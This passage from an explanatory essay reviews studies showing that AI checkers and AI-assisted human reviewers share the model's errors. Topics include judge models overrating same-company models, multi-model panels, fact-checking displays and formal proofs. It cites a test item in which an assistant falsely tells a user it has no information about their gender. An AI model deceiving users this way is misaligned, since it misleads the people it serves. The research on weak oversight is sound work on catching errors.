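Working alone, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. Human accuracy is the sum of two parts, one for the questions Sonnet got right and one for those it got wrong:

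unaided: 0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 62.5%

with ranked suggestions: 0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 61.7%

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. The last three rows of this table follow from the study's figures and the formula for shared error.

| | Unaided | With ranked suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| People right when Sonnet is right | 76.2% | 83.5% |
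| People right when Sonnet is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| At least one right | 78.0% | 72.4% |

For comparison, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60 on the study's test questions. By this measure, people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions were no more independent of Sonnet than Gemini was.

With subtasks, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

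The records suggest why people made fewer corrections. When the suggestions included the right answer but Sonnet's top choice was wrong, only 11% of raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one on a test of deception, and 16% did on a test of conversational replies. The subtask method was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on questions about culture Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

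In one deception question, an assistant had assumed that a user was male and told them that eating disorders were statistically less likely for their demographic group. When the user asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three unaided raters recognised this second message as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions gave reasons for both verdicts, and two of the three raters who saw them chose "not deceptive".

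A model's help can also lead raters to make errors that the model would not have made. Another question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different name that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias, which test whether treating groups differently is justified. These questions drew on legislation and medical sources, which many lay raters probably didn't know. The gain is large, but the set contained only 120 questions. But on factual questions that call for a web search, ranked suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistants had no search tool, while some unaided raters may have looked up answers, although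 nobody recorded whether they did.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate online study, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. They also classified questions by whether the model was right when it answered alone, not by whether the help on screen was right. They accepted datasets whose answer keys were at least 90% accurate. When the key is wrong on a question and a suggestion leads someone to the true answer, they count that as a lost correction. These problems make the size of the fall uncertain, but its direction is easier to believe because it appeared with both methods and fits the randomised experiments on films and puzzles, in which people adopted wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided.

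### The gain that nobody can yet collect

Unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions. A perfect selector, which always chose the right answer when either had it, would raise Sonnet's score from 65.3% to 78.0%. But Sonnet was right and people were wrong on another 15.5% of questions, so a selector that chooses the human answer on too many of these would lose more than it gains.

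Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even when they picked the selection rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone.

Sonnet's stated confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, its confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the human raters did worse, at 64%. Consistency was also a weak guide. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. Asking again can't reveal these self-consistent errors, so a rule based on consistency kept the model's answer each time.

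### When models agree with each other

Many projects avoid the cost of human reviewers by having one model check another, often from a different developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' mistakes differ. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

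Models can easily agree on errors more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People would probably converge on them too. A mistake in the answer key can also make two correct models look as if they share an error. But neither explanation easily accounts for why some pairs of models agree more than others. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. More accurate models may therefore need checking less often but be worse at checking each other.

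Shared errors also distort evaluations that use one model's answers as ground truth. Suppose a judge model is wrong on 20% of questions and a weaker model on 40%, with both wrong on 15%. They give the same wrong answer on 60% of those joint errors, or 9% of all questions, and the judge marks these answers as correct. The weaker model also gets credit for the 55% of questions that both answer correctly, but not for the 5% that only it gets right. Its measured accuracy is therefore 64%, although its true accuracy is 60%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real judges, which overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

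Choosing a checker from another developer may help less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activations to read its verdict. Errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

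This effect is weak partly because about half of the overlap came from the formula's first term, p₁p₂, which depends only on how often each model errs. The difference between families was also small compared with the difference between individual pairs, whose shared acceptance of false claims ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A team would learn more by testing its own pair of models on a sample of its material than by looking at who made them. But the models in this study judged prepared claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

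They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share at least one mistake. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted in their text output were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes". Such contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method missed the rest because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

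### Larger panels

Adding more models doesn't help much if they share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as ground truth. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

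effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. For human annotators on the three datasets, the corresponding figure was 4.0 to 5.8.

The majority answer of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%. All nine models chose the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel would probably look more reliable on clear factual questions.

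The correlation between each pair of checkers' errors doesn't fully determine how a larger panel will do. If three checkers are each wrong half the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of questions. Now suppose all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different checker is the only one wrong in each of the other three quarters. Each is still wrong half the time, and any two still have uncorrelated errors, but all three are wrong together twice as often.

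Chen (2026) argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this joint failure rate is the figure that matters. If all the models are wrong on the same share β of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. In Chen's test of 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), more than double the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a wrong answer key or a grading program that rejected a valid answer would also look like a joint failure.

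A low β doesn't guarantee a gain either. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. Four automatic selectors achieved almost none of that possible improvement, and one did clearly worse than always using the best model. Chen concludes that when leading models disagree, the wording of a question is of little help in predicting which one will be right.

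### A test with planted errors

Finding mistakes in a document differs from answering a question, because two reviewers can pool what they find. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this in 900 review sessions. The material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

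One review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The two models still missed many of the same errors. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have missed about 36% of the errors. They missed 43%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.31 between their misses.

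The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. In three runs Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so a second Claude review could add less than a review by GPT-5.4. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

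Claude scored highest on code, but on the tutorials every set-up with a different model as reviewer had a higher average score than every set-up with Claude. A different model also raises its own false alarms, however. About 9% of these apparently came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those cases the reviewer flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent.

Song, the sole author, lists serious limitations. Song used a program to match reviewers' comments to planted errors, and nobody checked the results by hand. The texts were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English. The program relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings and exaggerated the benefit of a second model. The headline result also uses one of the more favourable pairs of runs. Across all pairs, Claude with GPT-5.4 found 44.7% to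 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

### A shared taste in prose

Models can share preferences as well as factual errors. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item they would recommend. Human research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the item with GPT-4's description.

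| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

For products, people preferred the human descriptions, which suggests that the models did not favour the AI ones simply because they were better. But the human figures come from only 13 human assistants, and the models are now old. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, models and people chose them equally often. Some models also tended to pick the first description they were shown, in up to 73% of cases. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which keeps this tendency from favouring either the AI or the human text but pulls the measured preference towards 50%. The true preference may therefore be stronger in some models.

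The experiment gives a reason to suspect that AI reviewers miss more errors in AI text, but it doesn't show this because it tested recommendations, not fact-checking. The AI film summaries were based only on a title and a year, so a model that preferred one was choosing text written from memory over a summary by a human author. A human editor might find the same prose less persuasive.

### People compared with models on faked photographs

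Courts and insurers increasingly face photographs of damage that never happened. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef tested how well people and models detect them. They collected 200 genuine photographs of subjects such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six image generators to produce 1,200 synthetic counterparts. Each of 136 people judged ten genuine and ten synthetic images. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged all 1,400.

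People missed 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs. The models never rejected a genuine photograph but missed more than half of the fakes. The correlation between any two models was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between unaided people and a model. Part of the wider gap here may be noise, because many images had only one or two human judgements and individual slips lower a correlation.

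All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues compare this with 9.9%, the share expected if four average detectors failed independently. That baseline doesn't account for how much detection rates varied across the six generators. The models caught nearly all the images from one generator and 6% of those from another. Multiplying the models' miss rates separately for each generator and then averaging the results gives about 29%. Most of the overlap therefore arises because some generators' images are hard for every model to detect, and only about 10 percentage points are left to attribute to the models failing on the same individual images. Whatever the cause of the overlap, a fifth model of the same kind would catch few additional fakes.

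People seem to notice different things than models do. One synthetic image showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently classified it as real, and one cited its natural textures and lighting. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food like that.

Most people were right and most models were wrong on 18.8% of images, and most of both groups were wrong on 15.2%. So when most models were wrong, most people were right about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. People's detection rates were 48.5% and 51.0% on the two generators they found hardest. The low correlation between people and models makes people seem more able to help here than they are.

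The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 57.8% of the fakes without flagging any genuine photographs. If people then checked every image it had passed, and caught fakes from each generator at their usual rates, the study's figures roughly imply that the team would catch about 80% of the fakes. But people would also reject 36% of the genuine photographs. An insurer might accept that error rate if a rejection only led to a phone call, but not if it meant refusing the claim.

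### When another checker adds information

A person adds most when they know or can find something the model lacks, and form a view before seeing its answer. Shi and colleagues found that unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although people were less accurate overall than either model. On clearly described robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that people accepted. A second opinion from people is therefore more useful where carrying out an unsafe task would be much worse than refusing a safe one.

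Showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their judgement first, may preserve some of this independence, though this study tested neither.

A different model is a reasonable second checker if it is about as capable as the first and measurably fails on different items. It is probably more useful if it also works from different sources. Two models answering from memory may both have learned the superseded vote count, but if one of them retrieves parliament's corrected record, its answer can contradict the other's. This is an inference from how the errors arise, since none of these studies isolated the effect of giving two checkers different sources.

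When people and a model disagree, a simple feature of the answers can sometimes help a team decide which to believe. On the questions about culture, people had to mark several statements as true or false, and usually only one was true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and people disagreed with it, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When they disagreed and Sonnet had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20 times. Shi and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and it may not hold elsewhere. They had also written rules for choosing between answers, based on patterns in an earlier study, and had another model apply them. On the new questions, those rules did no better than always using the same source, so a team would need to check such a rule on its own material before relying on it.

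## What helps people catch biased output

Warnings and payment for accuracy are meant to make reviewers more careful. A second model can offer another opinion, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Other remedies change how people check, for example by hiding the AI's verdict or asking people to judge a claim before they see the AI's answer. These usually take extra time, and each cannot catch some errors.

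### Evidence without a verdict

An AI fact-checker can show a reviewer the pages it found, the passages it considers relevant, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which of these help. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority judgment served as ground truth.

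The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

Working alone, the assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people recruited online were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. To test whether the assistant could still help people on these sentences, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had only ordinary web searches to help them, and each of the others saw a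 different selection of the assistant's output. The table shows how often individuals were right.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures. A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, which would reduce the gain from quotations from 6 points to 4.)

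Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict made people follow it more often whether it was right or wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. A verdict with a confidence score also made people less accurate when the assistant was wrong, even though every display warned that the information could be misleading. Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference, and neither did two opposing arguments side by side. People may have ignored the arguments because there was so much to read.

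The third row suggests that showing everything is rarely the best policy. If people kept responding at these rates, they would be more accurate with quotations alone whenever the assistant was right less than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting every verdict without human review would be more accurate than either kind of help. The exact 74–76% range means little because these were unusually hard sentences, but its narrowness illustrates how little a reviewer adds after seeing the AI's conclusion.

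People also spent longer on each sentence with any kind of help than without it, and longest with search results alone. In a later round, after many of the raters had practised, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

Hiding the verdict doesn't remove the assistant's influence, because the assistant still chooses the searches and quotations. If it finds only the blog post about the New Zealand marriage bill, the reviewer will see a genuine quotation saying that 78 members voted in favour.

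### Sending people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues also used the assistant's confidence to decide which sentences needed human review. They accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the rest. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, although people judged only 15% of the sentences.

When people also saw search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. The paper attributes the extra two points to this help, but people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some had more practice than the unaided group. In the later round, accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without, so practice probably explains much of the gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

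The method's greater weakness is that nobody reviews the sentences where the assistant's confidence is above the threshold. Those sentences accounted for roughly 125 of its about 236 errors. Confidence here measures how consistently the assistant repeats a verdict, so the method misses errors it makes consistently. Having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how common these errors are.

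### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding an explanation, links to sources, or both to an AI's answers. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open Theta's links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

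| Theta's answer came with | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 | −0.33 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 | 0.10 |

The last column is calculated from the group averages, counting a rejection of Theta's answer as flagging an error. A negative d′ means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

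Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree. The criterion, c, which measures that willingness, rose from 0.61 to 0.86, while d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, improved only slightly. Sources raised d′ by nearly 0.5 and hardly changed c. But people with sources still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in how many wrong answers they caught.

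A likely reason is that Theta's explanations were hard to check without opening a source. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A worked calculation can be that easy to check, but a paragraph of unfamiliar facts usually isn't.

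Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Across all questions with sources, people who opened one spent about twice as long as those who didn't. More careful participants may have been more likely to open sources, so these figures probably overstate the effect of opening one.

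Sources can also reassure people without informing them. When Theta was wrong in this experiment, sources raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but *Just Checking* (2025), an essay on trust in AI, describes research by Li and Aral in which references increased people's trust in AI content even when the references were wrong or invented.

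Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People gave the right answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. However, the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may also have been easier in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for users. That could help the roughly 70% who missed or ignored them here, but it wouldn't help when an explanation repeats the same mistake throughout.

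### Judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. In a common version for AI, people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, note that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

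Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric care. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help the most.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing with generative AI by having 214 people work on writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Yet people thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, and combining the two may have been useless or even harmful. User satisfaction is therefore a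 poor way to choose between such exercises.

These participants examined the AI's plan without first forming an independent view. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students answered first, but a language model still persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers they had been confident in. Recording an answer therefore isn't enough to make people keep it when an AI argues persuasively against it. The experiments can't show whether answering first offered some protection, because every student did so.

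Judging first also gives up much of the time AI assistance might save, since the reviewer has to attempt the whole task. It offers little protection to someone who knows nothing about the subject. A reviewer who has never heard of the New Zealand vote can only record "I don't know". That record would still be useful, because an editor could later see that the approved figure rested entirely on the AI's answer.

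### Making a check easy

If people rarely open sources on their own, a system could offer or require a check. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Some people had no way to verify it in the system, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which was optional for some and required for the rest.

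People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even blatant falsehoods such as a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar explain that a conversational style makes people less likely to draw on the common belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, so they become less sceptical.

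The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a verification button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. For this group, the comparison may exaggerate the effect of clicking, because people who already doubted the answer were probably more likely to check.

The assistant's information was also always false, so a button that made people distrust everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them tell true claims from false ones. A fairer test would include true answers and measure both sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c).

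Optional checks may also miss the people who need them most. In an experiment by Yazan (2026), over-reliance persisted even though participants could question the chatbot further and search the web. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer. Some people checked regardless of the answer, while others accepted answers by default. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This is only an association, and another AI could still repeat a widely copied mistake. A required check reaches people who wouldn't choose one, but it also adds time when the answer is correct.

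### What a citation leaves out

A link points the reviewer to a source, but that may not be enough to judge the claim. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) set out conditions under which a person has adequate grounds to rely on a particular AI answer. The system must communicate its limits, let users inspect and challenge its answers, and avoid discounting the knowledge of particular people or communities. In their view, doing well on one condition can't compensate for failing another.

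They call the second condition epistemic access, and it has three parts. Users must be able to verify that the evidence supports the specific claim, to see why the system selected that evidence and what it may have left out, and to contest the answer and get it corrected.

Suppose an AI system answers that 78 members voted for the marriage bill and links to the blog post. The link meets the first requirement because the post gives that figure. It doesn't show whether the system also found parliament's corrected record, or why it used the blog post instead. A reviewer who finds the corrected figure of 80 also needs a way to correct the answer, or the next person who asks may get 78 again.

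The first requirement can be demanding by itself. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a study by Magesh and colleagues, who tested three AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Some answers cited cases that didn't exist, and others cited real cases that didn't support the claim, which is harder to detect. A lawyer has to find the relevant passage, decide whether it states a binding ruling or only a passing remark, check that the case is still good law, and compare the passage with the AI's wording. These checks may repeat much of the research that the tool was supposed to save.

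Users can also misinterpret a system's attempts to communicate its limits. Karnatak and colleagues describe a question-answering system for professionals that initially had only about 50 reports and declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions. Users took this as a sign that it didn't work well. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the system declined fewer than 10% of questions, and users could more easily see a refusal as a judgement about the evidence. A system may therefore need to answer enough questions before people take its refusals seriously.

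The framework describes what to look for but doesn't set thresholds, and nobody has yet shown that systems that meet its conditions help people catch more errors. Reviewers need some access to the evidence to find errors, because a record of 95% correct answers doesn't help them identify the other 5%. One could object that people sensibly rely on many sources they can't inspect, such as a colleague with a long record of being right. Such a record does justify some trust, but the framework is meant for high-stakes settings.

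### An X-ray experiment with a complete record

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which people and AI agents corrected each other during real work. One scientist directed a group of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. The team mapped the structure of thin films of nanoparticles in three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. A lead agent coordinated the work, while others operated the equipment, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live maps of the results.

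The system kept every message. Afterwards, an auditing agent identified who had introduced, noticed and fixed each corrected error. The ranges in this table cover the three sessions.

| | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Lead agent introduced the error | 45–61% |
| Lead agent noticed the error, including its own | 41–48% |
| Scientist noticed someone else's error | 8–18% |
| Two or more participants were involved | 59–68% |
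| One participant introduced, noticed and fixed the error | 7–13% |

The scientist also made mistakes, such as giving the wrong data folder and a measurement that was off by a factor of ten. The agents caught both. The scientist personally fixed an error only once, and mostly helped correct errors by noticing when results looked wrong.

In the third session, for example, the smallest allowed distance between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres. The lead agent checked and confirmed this setting, but the scientist saw on the live map that the measurements were still falling on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The agent that chose the positions then found and fixed the fault in its code.

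The map could reveal this fault because it showed what the equipment had actually done. The setting was correct, so checking it would have found nothing wrong. Many programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues ran extra tests with the same weakness as that check. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist judged whether the results made physical sense. Because they looked at different evidence, their errors were probably less alike than those of two reviewers reading the same text.

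The agents saved time even with the checking included. A basic autonomous experiment at this facility used to take about six hours to set up, and such work typically needs three experts. With the agents, one scientist needed about two hours.

However, the audit counts only errors that someone corrected, so it can't show what share of all errors the team caught. It also didn't compare the team with a scientist working without agents, and all the results come from one scientist at one facility. The auditing agent used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. A human annotator reviewed samples of the sequences it had reconstructed and confirmed 62% to 86% of them, depending on the sample. The finding that most corrections involved several participants still held when the researchers kept only the sequences that two OpenAI models both confirmed.

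### Proofs that a program can check

Programs called proof checkers can check some claims about software. In formal verification, someone writes a precise mathematical statement of what the software does, and a person or an AI writes a proof of it. The proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. If one doesn't, the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing the proof. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately, and fluent wording has no effect on it.

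In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied this method to 123 widely used open-source software libraries. Engineers normally test such libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Fuzzing can try only some possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 test programs that no input smaller than 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check.

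According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), formal verification used to take experts years, and Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the result in its title. A proof checker removes the need for people to review that much text, which no human team could do.

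People still have to decide whether the proved statement is the right one. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a billing program ignored refunds. A proof that the program never crashes could be valid but would not reveal the missing refunds. An attempt to prove that the balance always equals charges minus refunds would fail, exposing the defect. But if an AI wrote both the code and the statement, it might leave refunds out of both, and the checker would accept the proof.

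Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but the refund example supports it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Anthropic's proofs, for instance, apply to a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and of the Linux operating system. If the model differs from the real machine in a relevant way, the guarantee may not hold.

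Reviewing a statement usually takes much less work than reviewing a whole program, and people can test the statement with examples, such as a charge followed by an equal refund. But a reviewer can still approve a statement that seems clear without noticing what it omits, as readers do with summaries.

Most claims in AI-written text can't be proved this way because they depend on evidence about the world. A proof checker could confirm that 78 votes plus two proxy votes make 80, but someone would still have to find out that the party whips had forgotten the proxy votes.

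## How accepted errors enter the record and later models

Once a reviewer approves a wrong sentence, it can serve as evidence for the next reviewer. Suppose an AI system summarises the hay fever trial as "The spray reduces hay fever symptoms", and a clinic puts that on its website without mentioning that participants over 65 did not improve. A magazine writer asks another AI system about hay fever in older people. The system retrieves the clinic's page, and the writer recommends the spray to readers of any age. An online encyclopedia then cites the magazine. When a 70-year-old asks a third AI system about the spray, it finds that the clinic, the magazine and the encyclopedia agree, and cites all three.

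Agreement among sources is much weaker evidence when they copy one another. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the spray helps 70-year-olds, and a source is four times as likely to recommend it if it does help than if it doesn't. Three independent recommendations would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, raising the probability to 98%. If the second and third sources only repeat the first, the odds are multiplied by just 4, and the probability rises to 80%. If the reader then finds that the first source had no evidence about older people, the probability returns to 50%.

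An accepted error can reappear in AI output through retrieval or training. A search system may find a new page containing the error within days. Training takes longer, but the model can then repeat the error without showing a source. Developers can also store reviewers' decisions as labels and use them to train and test models.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to see how far a false claim would spread. The disease supposedly discolours the skin around the eyes after exposure to blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she wanted to show students how language models acquire information.

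| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The name first appears in a blog post on Medium |
| April 2024 | A first fake study appears on Preprints.org, and chatbots describe the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | A second fake study appears on Preprints.org |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article cites the second study |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
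| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second study |

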